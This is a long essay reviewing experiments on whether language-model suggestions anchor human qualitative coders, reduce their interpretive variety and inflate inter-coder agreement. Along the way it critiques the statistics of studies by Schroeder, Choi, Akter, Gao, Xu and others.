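Reviewing a suggested code is easier than coding a passage from scratch, because the reviewer can get by with judging whether the code is acceptable instead of working out what the passage means. In interpretive work, many different codes can be acceptable for the same passage.

Suppose a passage supports five defensible codes, and analysts working alone would choose each equally often. If a model suggests one of them, reviewers who ask only whether it is acceptable will all approve it, although only a fifth would have chosen it themselves. The other four interpretations are then missing from the analysis, and an accuracy test would find no error because the approved code is defensible.

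*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports that people decline to answer questions far less often when AI advice is available. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined 44% of the questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could request its advice. In another, where the advice appeared automatically, the share fell from 35% to 1%. Small payments for accuracy did not bring the share of questions declined back to the level seen without AI.

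Analysts can say "I don't know" by leaving a passage uncoded or writing a memo about why it is puzzling. Marcoccia and colleagues did not study coding, but their results suggest that a ready-made code could discourage both. Welzel and Vincent cite a survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers described a shift from "doing" to "overseeing" when they used generative AI. One concern among Ornelas and colleagues' participants was that people using model-assisted coding would "agree with the code without being analytical". These remarks show that people recognise the danger, but not how often it happens.

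### Confidence without understanding

Analysts normally go back to the data when they are in doubt. If a model's suggestions make them more certain without improving their understanding, they will go back less often.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%. Their accuracy, averaged over problems the chatbot got right and problems it got wrong, rose only from about 46% to 51%. Marcoccia and colleagues found a wider gap. When people were not paid for accuracy, their confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while their share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The increase in confidence may also outlast the interaction. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed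 high after the system was gone.

Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, asked whether people notice how much they rely on AI. At a Chinese university, 342 undergraduates answered 24 reasoning and information-evaluation questions. All of them first answered each question alone, and two thirds then discussed it with GPT-5.4 before giving a final answer. Half of those who used the model also answered reflection questions, which reduced their acceptance of wrong advice. Among the model users who did not answer reflection questions, final answers matched the model's in 62.4% of the cases where it was wrong. Their confidence rose by 8.9 points, compared with 1.5 for students who worked alone.

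Students who used GPT-5.4 without reflection questions finished about 8 points more confident than students who didn't use the model, but they were also nearly 7 points more accurate, so their extra confidence was not clearly misplaced.

Ren also concludes that these students underestimated their reliance, but the published numbers conflict. Ren reports that the students' final answers matched the model's advice on 59% of questions. The advice was wrong on 33.7% of questions, and students followed it on 62.4% of those, or 21% of all questions. They rejected wrong advice on the remaining 12.7%. Even if they answered all of those correctly, at least 59.7 points of their 72.4% accuracy must have come from following correct advice, so their answers must have matched the model's on at least about 81% of questions. Ren may have confused the match rate with the share of questions on which students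 revised their answers towards the advice, which was 58.6%. Because the awareness score depends on the 59% figure, the study is poor evidence that people fail to notice their own reliance.

All these experiments can compare confidence with correctness. Reflexive thematic analysis has no correct answer, so researchers would instead have to test whether analysts who feel sure of their themes can also explain which interviews fit those themes badly. For now, the claim that model suggestions give qualitative analysts false confidence is an inference from other tasks.

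### Do better models make deference more reasonable?

For some kinds of coding, analysts clearly have good reason to accept machine suggestions by default. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of Shaw and Nave's work, notes that deferring can be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. Applying a precise codebook to thousands of short answers can be such a task. A careful reviewer finds on average one mistake in every ten labels if the model mislabels 10% of the answers, but only one in every hundred if it mislabels 1%. At the lower error rate, the reviewer may do more good by checking a sample and spending the remaining time on ambiguous cases.

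The experiments on wrong advice provide little evidence of how often deference does harm, because the researchers deliberately made the advice bad. Marcoccia and colleagues used bad advice because following AI advice is usually rational, which makes deference to good advice hard to criticise. They also tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash on their questions. All three models failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

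As models improve, their remaining errors become harder to correct. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, reliance was usually high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence that the chatbot was wrong. An analyst working with a very good model will rarely see such evidence, and will probably be paying less attention when a serious misreading does appear. Omissions may also become rarer, but those that remain will be just as invisible.

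In reflexive analysis, a model's accuracy is not enough to justify deferring to it, because the method requires the researcher's own interpretation. Accepting the model's reading may still benefit the study's readers if that reading is stronger than the analyst's, but the analyst can judge this only by comparing it with a serious attempt of their own.

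## How much do people's codes and themes change when a model's come first?

Because interpretive coding has no single set of correct codes, experimenters usually cannot count how often analysts accept bad suggestions. Instead, they compare how closely people's codes match the model's when they see its suggestions and when they don't. A large difference means that the suggestions changed the analysis, but not necessarily for the worse, since the unassisted codes may be wrong too.

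The baseline also depends heavily on who does the coding. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetoric in papers on language technology, had four people look for straw men in the same 151 items without a model's help. One found 7 and another found 42. Agreement between GPT-6 models and these coders was fairly low, about the same as agreement among the coders themselves. Against one of the coders, kappa was 0.14 to 0.17 when the models had only a definition and 0.27 when they also had examples coded by people. A current model's suggestions can therefore be far from what a particular analyst would have written.

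A single coder's threshold can also drift. The same paper cites research by Levari and colleagues in which people broadened a category as its members became rare. A convincing experiment needs many coders in each condition, or coders who work both with and without suggestions in a varied order.

### Suggested labels for 400 quotes

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, report the most thorough test so far of how suggestions affect people who apply a codebook. Its first author also led the interviews with twenty qualitative researchers. The preregistered experiment had 410 online workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. (The conference abstract by Schroeder and colleagues counts 350 workers.)

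The material was 400 quotes. Half came from small-group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic, and half came from conversations in Boston before its 2021 mayoral election. Community workers had written the New York codebook, which had 20 labels under seven headings. The Boston codebook had 41 labels under nine headings. Five people read each quote and ticked every label that applied. A label counted as the group's decision if at least three of the five ticked it.

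One group of annotators worked without suggestions. A second saw a line of "suggested tags" below each quote, and a third saw the same line with the tags attributed to AI. A fourth saw the suggested labels already highlighted in the interface. The suggestions came from a version of GPT-4 released in November 2023. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-text condition on the New York quotes with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and on the Boston quotes with GPT-4.

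Their main measure was the share of the model's labels for a quote that the annotators also gave. These are the results for New York with GPT-4:

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

When people saw no suggestions, their majority choices left out 60% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, they left out 13% to 19%, a drop of at least two thirds. Highlighting the labels in advance produced the most unanimity (38%, bottom row). When people saw text suggestions from Llama, their majority choices included 65% of its labels.

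Annotators liked the suggestions, rating them 1.24 on average on a scale from 0 (not helpful or accurate) to 2 (helpful or accurate overall). Telling annotators in the interface that the tags came from AI made no notable difference to the ratings.

Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions did not accept all of them, and the effect varied a lot between labels. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the annotators' majority labels using F1, which combines precision and recall. For "discussion of post-pandemic future", F1 was 0.81 with or without text suggestions, because annotators already agreed with the model. With suggestions, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.55 for "unmet community needs" and from 0.20 to 0.76 for "health education and support". Schroeder and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 interpreted this last label differently from the unaided annotators, and that people who saw its suggestions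 adopted its interpretation.

The experimenters also looked for signs that assisted annotators had stopped paying attention. They mixed two check questions into each person's quotes, using cases that nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed on. The failure rate was 11.6% overall and did not differ significantly between conditions.

This suggests that annotators were not grossly inattentive, but the check questions were easy by design, so a person could pass both and still accept the first plausible label on a difficult quote. Assisted annotators in New York also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community. The experiment had no independent measure of that understanding.

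### From 4 quotes to 19

One New York label shows how such a shift can change a finding. "Basing decisions on data" covers speakers who mention considering data, research or evidence when deciding about vaccination. A majority of those working unaided applied it to 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the three "intrinsic motivations" in the codebook. A majority of those who had seen GPT-4's text suggestions applied it to 19, tying it with "getting back to normal" for second place. A health department might conclude from the first count that evidence hardly entered into people's decisions, but take the second as a reason to publish more evidence.

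The published F1 scores show roughly what happened. F1 is twice the number of quotes that both people and the model labeled, divided by the sum of their separate totals. For this label, it was 0.36 without suggestions and 0.81 with them. Only one set of whole numbers fits both scores: GPT-4 suggested the label for 18 quotes, and unaided majorities had labeled 4 of those, while assisted majorities labeled 15.

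Unaided: (2 × 4) / (4 + 18) = 0.36

Assisted: (2 × 15) / (19 + 18) = 0.81

An appendix table gives GPT-4's count as 12, but that is inconsistent with the other figures. Even if all 12 had been among the 19, F1 could have been at most 24/31, or 0.77.

On this reconstruction, the assisted majorities rejected three of GPT-4's 18 suggestions and added four quotes of their own, so they were not accepting its suggestions automatically. But unaided majorities had passed over 14 of those 18 quotes, and the assisted majorities applied the label to at least 11 of the 14.

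The counts alone cannot settle which group read the quotes better. Those 11 quotes may have been mislabelled. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) found that its model often treated speakers as having used a criterion to reach a judgement when they had only discussed it. For example, someone who complains that the infection statistics kept changing has mentioned data, but may have decided about the vaccine for other reasons. On the other hand, an unaided annotator with 20 labels on the screen could easily forget a rare one.

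### Experts who draw up the list themselves

An earlier experiment by Choi and colleagues (2024), with four policy experts, covered both applying a codebook and deciding what its categories should be.

In the first stage, topic discovery, the experts listed the topics in a set of documents. These were closer to topic summaries than to themes in Braun and Clarke's sense. The pair who worked with a model's suggestions produced a shorter list than the pair who worked without them. The model's list overlapped considerably with the experts', but it missed five topics, which tended to be specific to particular documents.

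In the second stage, topic assignment, the experts marked which topics appeared in each paragraph. Their labels agreed with the model's 43.9% of the time on average without suggestions and 71.5% with them. The experts also worked 133.5% faster with suggestions.

The change in agreement is large, but the significance test overstates its certainty because it treats every paragraph as an independent observation, when only four people labelled them. If each of four experts labels 50 paragraphs, and results from the same expert have a correlation of 0.1 because some experts follow suggestions more readily than others, the 200 paragraphs carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 49 × 0.1), or 34, independent ones. More paragraphs from the same four experts would help only a little. The result is good evidence that these four people moved towards the model, but much weaker evidence about how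 far other experts would.

Some of the same researchers then ran a similar experiment with new people and documents. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six analysts studied 23 school improvement plans written by Missouri principals. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, generated the suggestions. The researchers added a condition in which analysts saw the suggestions with a prominent warning about anchoring and a request to be extra critical.

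Two analysts in each condition worked on topic discovery. The unaided pair listed 15 topics, the warned pair 11, and the assisted pair 8, the same number the model had listed. Choi and colleagues also found that the assisted list was shorter. Akter and colleagues describe the unaided list as more granular and a closer fit to the data.

The pattern is less clear for matches with the model's list. Four of the unaided pair's topics matched it, compared with three of the assisted pair's and seven of the warned pair's, so the pair told to resist the model had the most matches. Because only two people produced each list, this may just reflect who was in which pair. The differences in list length, in this experiment and the earlier one, may have the same explanation.

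All six analysts then discussed their lists and agreed on 13 topics, five of which had no counterpart in the model's list. One of the five was attendance. When unaided analysts later coded a new set of plans, they found attendance in an estimated 31% of passages, more than any other topic except academic goals. A team that had adopted GPT-4o mini's list unchanged would have had no topic for recording it. The six analysts also rejected two of the model's topics, "education" and "school improvement planning", as too broad.

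For topic assignment, the analysts applied the agreed list to 12 new plans, and each analyst worked under all three conditions. Agreement with the model was 54.6% without suggestions, 73.4% with them, and 71.4% with suggestions and the warning.

The three experiments can be roughly compared by how much of the original disagreement with the model its suggestions removed. That share was 68% to 78% for Schroeder and colleagues' New York annotators, 49% for Choi and colleagues' experts and 41% for Akter and colleagues' analysts. These figures are too different in kind to show whether the experts were more independent, because the first covers majority decisions about labels that the model had given, while the other two cover individuals' agreement with the model.

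Akter and colleagues also report that no single topic became significantly more or less common when analysts saw suggestions, which appears to contradict their other results. They conclude that the analysts were not significantly over-relying on the model.

That conclusion is too strong for a sample this small. For "academic assessments", the estimates are compatible with anything from about 12 percentage points fewer passages to 14 points more. A topic's total can also stay the same while the passages under it change. If an analyst moves a label from one passage to another where the model had put it, agreement with the model rises, but a study that reports only how common each theme was would miss this kind of influence.

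In a newer experiment, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same annotators label one dataset without help and then correct a model's labels in a second round. Annotators agreed with each other much more in the second round, and the distribution of labels and the combinations in which they occurred changed significantly. The model's own labels did not show similar shifts, so a difference in the texts is a less likely explanation. Practice is harder to rule out because everyone did the unaided round first.

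People and models can also influence each other. *LLMCode* (2025) describes two studies in which 26 designers refined a model's codes and adapted their own perspectives in response to its suggestions. The final codes may then differ both from the model's and from what the designers would have written alone, so a measure of agreement with the model would understate how much the designers' codes changed.

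### Why one group sped up and another did not

Choi and colleagues' experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues predicted that their annotators would speed up too, but the annotators did not. In New York, annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without suggestions, 66 seconds with highlighted labels, 78 or 79 seconds with text suggestions from GPT-4, and 91 seconds with suggestions from Llama. In Boston, the average rose from 72 to 84 seconds.

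Part of the difference is due to the time annotators in the assisted conditions spent rating how helpful the suggestions were for each quote. But the rating cannot explain all of it. To match the gain in Choi and colleagues' experiment, the New York annotators would have had to finish a quote in about 23 seconds, not counting the rating, so the rating would have had to take more than 40 seconds.

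The tasks probably differed in how much work a suggestion could save. Schroeder and colleagues' quotes averaged 592 characters, roughly a hundred words, and annotators had to go through seven sets of boxes with or without help. Suggested tags gave them more to read and compare with the quote. An expert who treats the model's labels as a draft, and changes only what looks wrong, can skip much of the search. Payment may also matter. Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing whether annotators would approve suggestions more quickly under a different payment scheme.

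Akter and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether suggestions generally make experts faster. Their design closely resembled the earlier one, yet analysts with suggestions were only about two seconds faster per plan than unaided analysts, who took 384 seconds. Warned analysts were about two minutes faster, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. In the assignment stage, the warned analysts also processed more words per minute than the others, though everyone did the warned plans last and had more practice by then. The gain of 133.5% may therefore be due more to the four people and their documents than to a general effect of assisted coding.

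The New York annotators took longer with suggestions and still adopted most of them, so working time is a poor way to detect overreliance. A project log showing that analysts spent a full minute on every code is weak evidence that they considered an alternative.

### Agreement that the model supplies

Coders who see the same suggestions will agree more, even if none of them has understood the codebook any better.

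In Akter and colleagues' experiment, average kappa between analysts was 0.57 without suggestions, 0.71 with them and 0.69 with the warning. A team that required 0.70 would have gone back to discuss its definitions after coding without suggestions, but carried on after coding with them. These averages come from only two pairs of analysts, and kappa rose much more with suggestions for one pair (0.48 to 0.72) than for the other (0.65 to 0.69). But the direction matches Francis and colleagues' findings and the rise in unanimous labels in New York.

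Adding more coders does not solve this, because a majority vote removes mistakes only if people make different ones. If five annotators each misread a quote 30% of the time, independently of one another, at least three of them will be wrong about 16% of the time, so the vote nearly halves the error. If all five follow the same bad suggestion, the vote is wrong every time that suggestion is. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Fort and Sagot, who found that people's errors were more systematic when they corrected a machine's labels than when they worked alone. The paper also warns that studies may overestimate the quality of corrected labels if they judge it by coder agreement.

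The same circularity affects tests of the models. To measure how well a model codes, researchers need reference labels, and the easiest way to get them is to have people correct the model's own output. Schroeder and colleagues show how much this raises a model's score. On the New York quotes, the same GPT-4 output had an average F1 of 0.47 against labels from people who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had. Llama's score, also for unchanged output, rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

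Researchers who know that a model's output can anchor their judgment can still be exposed to that risk. For *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, one researcher audited 60 passages per code, all of which a model had marked as positive, and read the model's rationale for each. The rule was to judge validity only from the passage and the code's definition, and to use the rationale only to find the relevant words and classify mistakes. The paper acknowledges that anchoring could still occur. A rationale is hard to forget after reading it, and the audit had no comparison group of auditors who never saw the rationales. The audit also could not show what the model had missed, because the sample contained only passages that the model had marked.

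Using one model to help people label and evaluating a different one would not fully solve the problem either. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's, the average F1 was 0.62, well above either model's score against labels from unaided people, so labels that people produced with GPT-4's help would probably raise Llama's score as well.

### Deference or useful correction?

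An annotator who moves towards the model's label may have accepted it without thinking, or may have reread the quote and realised that the label was right. Both raise agreement by the same amount.

There is good evidence that models catch things people miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts in several languages reveal about their speakers, annotators made their own judgements before seeing the model's labels. The model had found cases they overlooked, such as an Italian speaker exclaiming that something did not look vegetarian, which counted as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. The annotators were labeling large batches, more than 10,000 instances in all, and people get tired doing that kind of work.

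*Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) examined cases where the benchmark had counted a model's code as wrong because it differed from a person's. In 66% of the false positives and 74% of the false negatives on Reddit posts, the person's code had strayed from the codebook's definition. The same was true of 96% of the false positives on a dataset about sustainability. These are the developers' judgements about their own tool, so they may be generous. Even if the true rates were half as high, a good deal of the apparent error would be the human coders'.

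Schroeder and colleagues' baseline may have similar faults. Their unaided annotators were crowdworkers whose agreement in a pilot was only low to medium. The printed codebook also uses the same remark, about a church helping someone find childcare, as its example for both fear of the virus and civic organisations. If some of GPT-4's suggestions drew annotators' attention to the definitions, part of the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 was improvement.

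But correction probably does not explain the whole shift. The suggestions changed how people applied labels on which GPT-4 had started very far from the unaided majority, including "health education and support" at 0.20. If this were only correction, most unaided annotators would have had to misread the label and then recognise the right reading as soon as a model offered it. That could happen with one poorly defined label, but it is less likely with many at once. The annotators' own statements do not settle the question, because people would report more confidence whether they had deferred to the model or learned from it.

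Existing data could help show whether people defer to a model's suggestions or use them to see what is in a quote. GPT-4 and Llama often suggested different labels for the same New York quotes. Annotators assisted by GPT-4 and those assisted by Llama should differ about as much as the two models do if they mainly defer, but agree much more than the models do if the suggestions mainly help them read the quotes. The average scores of 0.79 are consistent with both explanations. Schroeder and colleagues released their annotations, so a researcher could make this comparison without recruiting anyone.

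The answer matters most for work with a fixed codebook, where a label can follow its definition more or less closely. Francis and colleagues interpret the convergence in their data as an erosion of human subjectivity, but someone who regards differences between annotators as noise would call it a gain in consistency.

With newer models, more of the changes people make to their codes might be corrections. The main experiments used GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, all well behind the models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated them with current ones. A better model would probably not have left attendance off a list of topics in school plans. But there may be little or no improvement for codes as contested as the straw men, where GPT-6 matched individual coders no better than they matched each other. For those codes, a shift towards the model would only mean that more people had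 adopted the same reading.

### Planted errors

The most direct way to tell whether people are deferring to a model or being corrected by it is to plant suggestions known to be poor and see whether people accept them. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on interview coding. The closest study, by Beck and colleagues, used a task with definite answers.

The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a value that was attributed to an AI but written by the researchers, and marked the value as correct or incorrect. The first three values were either all correct or all incorrect, to test whether early impressions of the AI would affect later judgements, and they did not. The results come from the other seven tables, four of which had an incorrect value.

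How often people caught a mistake depended on what it took to notice it. They caught 82% of values with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught 31% of values that were in the table but broke one of the rules about what counted.

This looks bad for qualitative coding, where a poor code usually resembles the third kind of mistake. The words are in the passage, but they may not mean what the code says. Beck and colleagues also found that workers with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong values, so attitude could affect the result even in a task with clear rules.

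However, the experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions. Some of the 69% who approved the rule-breaking value might have chosen it on their own, because the rules were hard. Another table supports this suspicion. The AI suggested a correct value for the phone company BlackBerry, but recognizing it as correct required knowing the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers judged it correctly. Most rejected the value because they did not understand the rule, and the same confusion could have led others to accept an incorrect one.

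An experiment on interview coding would need to avoid this ambiguity. Experienced analysts could agree in advance on codes that clearly misread their passages, and the experimenters could mix these with good codes. One group would see the mixed codes as suggestions, and a second would code the same passages alone. If unaided coders rarely made the planted misreadings but assisted coders often approved them, deference would be the likely explanation. If both groups misread the passages equally often, the suggestions would have added few errors beyond those caused by the difficulty of the material.

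## Does research experience protect against overreliance?

Many of the people in these experiments were crowdworkers or students, so the results may not apply to someone who has coded interviews for years. An experienced analyst is better at recognising a shallow code and has practised finding alternatives. But the policy experts in Choi and colleagues' study shifted substantially towards the model's labels, so knowing a subject is not enough protection by itself.

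Nobody appears to have given large groups of novices and experienced researchers the same interviews and suggestions, then counted how many suggestions each group accepted. Most of the available studies include only one of the two groups, and some involve only three or four people.

### Four medical students and a coding tool

Xu, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Health Care Thematic Analysis Using a Multiagent Large Language Model*, tested whether beginners could improve a model's codes. They used interviews in which 12 older heart failure patients in a Houston hospital described how they coped with their medication. Two senior investigators coded the transcripts and developed themes, which two more then refined. The senior investigators' analysis was the standard for judging everyone else's.

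The tool, CoTI, uses two models that are now well behind the best. QwQ-32B writes detailed instructions, and GPT-4o mini follows them to select and code quotations. GPT-4o mini does this three times for each transcript, and CoTI pools the resulting codes.

Four medical students who had not worked on the original study coded seven of the transcripts between them, first by hand and then with CoTI. The tool showed its quotations and codes beside the transcript. Students could accept them, ask for another attempt, or write feedback for the model to act on.

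Two people rarely word a code identically, so Xu and colleagues compared codes by cosine similarity. An embedding model turns each code into a long list of numbers, or vector, and gives phrases with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b measures how close those directions are:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If each code were represented by only two numbers, (4, 3) and (3, 4) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.

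For each senior code, Xu and colleagues found the most similar code on the other list, then averaged the similarity scores. Suppose the seniors had two codes, and a student's closest matches scored 0.6 and 0.3, for an average of 0.45. If the student adds a code that matches the second senior code at 0.5, the average rises to 0.55. Adding a code unlike anything the seniors wrote leaves the average unchanged. The measure therefore resembles recall, and longer lists tend to score higher, including those that CoTI makes by pooling three runs.

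On many transcripts, CoTI's codes matched the seniors' codes more closely than the students' manual codes did. Student feedback improved the match on four transcripts, where the tool alone had scored roughly 0.35 to 0.40. On the other three, where it had scored at least 0.45, feedback made the match worse. Xu and colleagues concluded that collaboration improved only marginally on the tool alone.

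### Deference, inexperience or chance

Xu and colleagues hypothesize that the students may have shown automation bias. The students generally rated CoTI highly for accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness, so they may have seen little reason to question it. But other explanations fit the results at least as well.

The transcripts on which student feedback lowered the similarity score are weak evidence that students deferred to the tool. Extra codes cannot lower this score, so it can fall only if codes that resembled the seniors' disappeared or changed. A student who simply approved the tool's codes would not have changed the score. A student who knew little about treating heart failure, however, could have steered the model away from a good code. Xu and colleagues also raise this possibility, noting that the students may have lacked the same specialist knowledge as the tool.

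Chance could produce the same pattern. GPT-4o mini's codes vary from run to run, so some of the tool's high and low scores were probably due to chance. If the students' sessions started from fresh runs, the high scores would tend to fall and the low ones to rise, even if every student had accepted the first output. Seven transcripts are too few to rule this out.

The fixed order of the tasks makes the results even harder to interpret. Because the students had coded by hand first, they should have been less prone to anchoring. They may also have been tired of the transcripts by then, and less willing to question the tool's output. They knew the interviews better the second time, which would have improved their assisted coding even if the tool had been useless.

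One student, investigator D, gave CoTI full marks for trust but reported that it had missed codes in every transcript. These answers are compatible, since a person can believe that every code on a list is sound and still find the list incomplete. D had found 47 codes by hand, compared with the tool's 41, and could check the tool's list against them. Reviewers who start from a model's codes have no list of their own to compare, so omissions are hard for them to notice.

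D's hand coding was slightly less similar to the seniors' coding than CoTI's was (0.41 compared with 0.45). Investigator A's was less similar still, yet A trusted the tool less than the other students did. Four students provide little evidence about trust in general, but this result is a reason not to use a trust questionnaire to identify who is overrelying.

The seniors never used CoTI, so the experiment cannot show whether their experience would have helped. How often the students accepted the first output and what they asked the model to change would be better evidence of whether they deferred to it.

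### Earlier experiments with novices

Two experiments from 2023, both led by Jie Gao, recorded more of what novices did. They predate the use of large language models in most coding tools. The coding suggestions in both came from a small text classifier that learned from codes people had already entered, so it could only repeat interpretations people had already made.

Gao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Human-AI Interaction on User Trust and Reliance*, had 30 novices code restaurant reviews. They had each participant write short codes (one to three words), long codes (four to six words) or a mixture. Everyone coded some reviews sentence by sentence, some paragraph by paragraph, and some by selecting whatever passages they liked. The tool offered up to ten of the participant's own earlier codes, with a confidence score for each.

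The 30 participants, all novices, chose a suggested code 32% of the time when they selected their own passages, 26% when they coded sentences and 16% when they coded paragraphs. Individuals varied far more than these averages. With freely selected passages, one person ignored every suggestion and another accepted 73% of them. Six participants had an acceptance rate above 50%. Because novices vary this much, a study that compares a few experts with a few novices could easily find a large difference unrelated to experience.

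Participants' ratings of the suggestions did not match how often they used them. When they could choose both the passage and the length of the code, they rated the suggestions 1.4 out of 5 for helpfulness but used them for 32% of their codes. When they wrote long codes for whole paragraphs, they rated the suggestions 4.3, but no group that coded paragraphs chose them more than 19% of the time. Gao and colleagues explain that people often took ideas from a suggestion and wrote their own version. The acceptance rate does not capture this influence, so a low rate does not prove that someone worked independently.

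Six more people then coded without suggestions. For short codes on single sentences, a typical coder with suggestions wrote "bad food" where a typical unaided coder wrote "cold, old fries" or "dislike burger set". The published example lists contain 14 different codes with suggestions and more than 40 without. Long codes on paragraphs differed little. The comparison is informal and involves very few unaided coders, but it illustrates how someone can lose detail by reusing codes, even their own.

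Gao, Choo and colleagues (2023), in *CoAIcoder*, studied 32 pairs of people with no experience of qualitative analysis. Each pair coded two mock job interviews separately, discussed their codes to make a codebook, and then applied it to a third interview. There were four ways of working, with eight pairs in each:

| Source of suggestions | Kappa before discussion | Different codes before discussion | Different codes after discussion | Kappa with the codebook |
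|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 14.9 | 6.0 | 0.51 |
| The coder's own codes | 0.16 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 0.65 |
| Both partners' codes, one coding after the other | 0.31 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 0.53 |
| Both partners' codes, coding at the same time | 0.29 | 10.5 | 6.1 | 0.64 |

Suggestions based on a coder's own codes made little difference before the discussion. Suggestions that included a partner's codes nearly doubled agreement and reduced the number of different codes by about a third. Participants believed that an AI had generated the suggestions that came from their partner. Convenience cannot explain the difference, because people who saw only their own codes could also click on a code instead of typing it. Seeing someone else's interpretation is the more likely cause, and a language model's suggestions also show an analyst another interpretation.

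After the discussion, the four groups no longer differed significantly in agreement or number of codes. With only eight pairs per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the number of codes doesn't show whether the pairs kept the same ideas. But the most common codes were similar in all four groups, which suggests that discussion recovered at least the main topics. Two people who both coded from one language model's suggestions might recover less, because neither would bring an independent reading to the discussion.

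Gao and colleagues speculate that experts would rely less on such a tool, but they did not test any. Before building it, they interviewed eight researchers with one and a half to nine years of experience, and six raised the concern that seeing colleagues' codes would influence their own. One, a postdoctoral researcher with seven years' experience, called this the main difficulty of coding in a team. Experienced researchers may be better at recognising the problem, but the six who raised it did not consider themselves immune.

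### Researchers who overruled the model

*Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* describes three researchers who were trained in qualitative analysis and knew Ghana's education system. Each coded one interview about teacher training with a customised GPT tool that guided them through the analysis in stages. They then revised its output with tracked changes and wrote about their decisions.

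All three coders said they had kept the final say. Coder 3 gave the clearest example, deleting the category "Professional (dis)engagement" because the interviewee was still doing the job under considerable strain. The replacement, "Professional challenges", is vaguer but does not imply that the interviewee had given up. Coder 2 drew on personal experience of teaching to change a remark about "extra time and effort" to "emotional labor and professional strain". A reflexive analyst could defend this change as interpretation, but a stricter coder might want evidence that the interviewee meant it.

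The records are less decisive than the researchers' accounts. The three researchers made 15, 15 and 8 changes or comments, 38 in all. Eighteen were rewordings, 12 were comments, five were insertions of new codes or quotations, and only three were deletions or changes of category. Some rewordings altered very little, such as changing "epistemological disconnects" to "epistemological disjuncture".

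Anchoring would produce this pattern, in which analysts improve the model's codes but seldom replace them. The pattern would also appear if most of the codes were good. The study does not report how many codes the tool generated, so 15 changes could be a thorough revision or a light edit. It also has no baseline of analysts coding without the tool.

The log may also undercount the coders' revisions. Coder 1 reported deleting any code that lost the contextual meaning, and an appendix describes deletions in several segments, but the summary lists only one deletion or change of category for Coder 1. One entry may therefore cover several codes. The coders also knew that their revisions were the study's data, which could have encouraged them to revise more than usual.

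The researchers relied more on the tool when checking for omissions. Coder 1 asked the tool, "Does this cover the entire transcript?", and the tool matched each paragraph to coded extracts and flagged passages without codes. This can reveal a skipped passage, but an analyst would have to reread the interview to find a second meaning in a passage that already has a code.

*Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* reports on four researchers, two of them novices, who used ChatQDA, a chat tool running the small open model gpt-oss-20b. The study describes their attitude as "conditional trust". They found the tool acceptable for extracting quotations but doubted its labels and its grasp of implied meaning. On average, they rated its trustworthiness 3 out of 5.

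Some of the participants' criticisms required careful checking. One participant noticed that the tool had found eight excerpts but treated them as ten when it assigned codes. Another complaint was that the tool captured an interviewee's opening claim but ignored the example that came later. These faults may be rare in current models. The study also did not count how many suggestions each researcher accepted or compare the novices with the others, so although it offers good examples of scrutiny, it provides no evidence that experience caused it.

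Some of Ornelas and colleagues' participants were similarly sceptical, questioning whether a model would reach consistent conclusions from similar datasets. But such doubts do not guarantee independent judgement. Skitka's students knew their automated aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong recommendations.

Accepting a model's codes is not always deference, since an experienced analyst who keeps most of them may think they are better. In Martinez Montes and colleagues' blind comparison, four evaluators preferred the model's code to one by experienced researchers in 58 of 95 choices. They described the model's codes as concise and specific, though they also credited the human codes with thematic depth. Because the comparison was blind, the evaluators could not have been deferring to a machine, although polished wording may still have swayed them.

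### Scepticism without better judgement

An experiment on tutoring compared people with and without relevant training more directly, although its task had right answers. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online research platform. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise was effective, for example whether it recognised the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4 supplied suggestions, and the researchers arranged for 80% to be correct.

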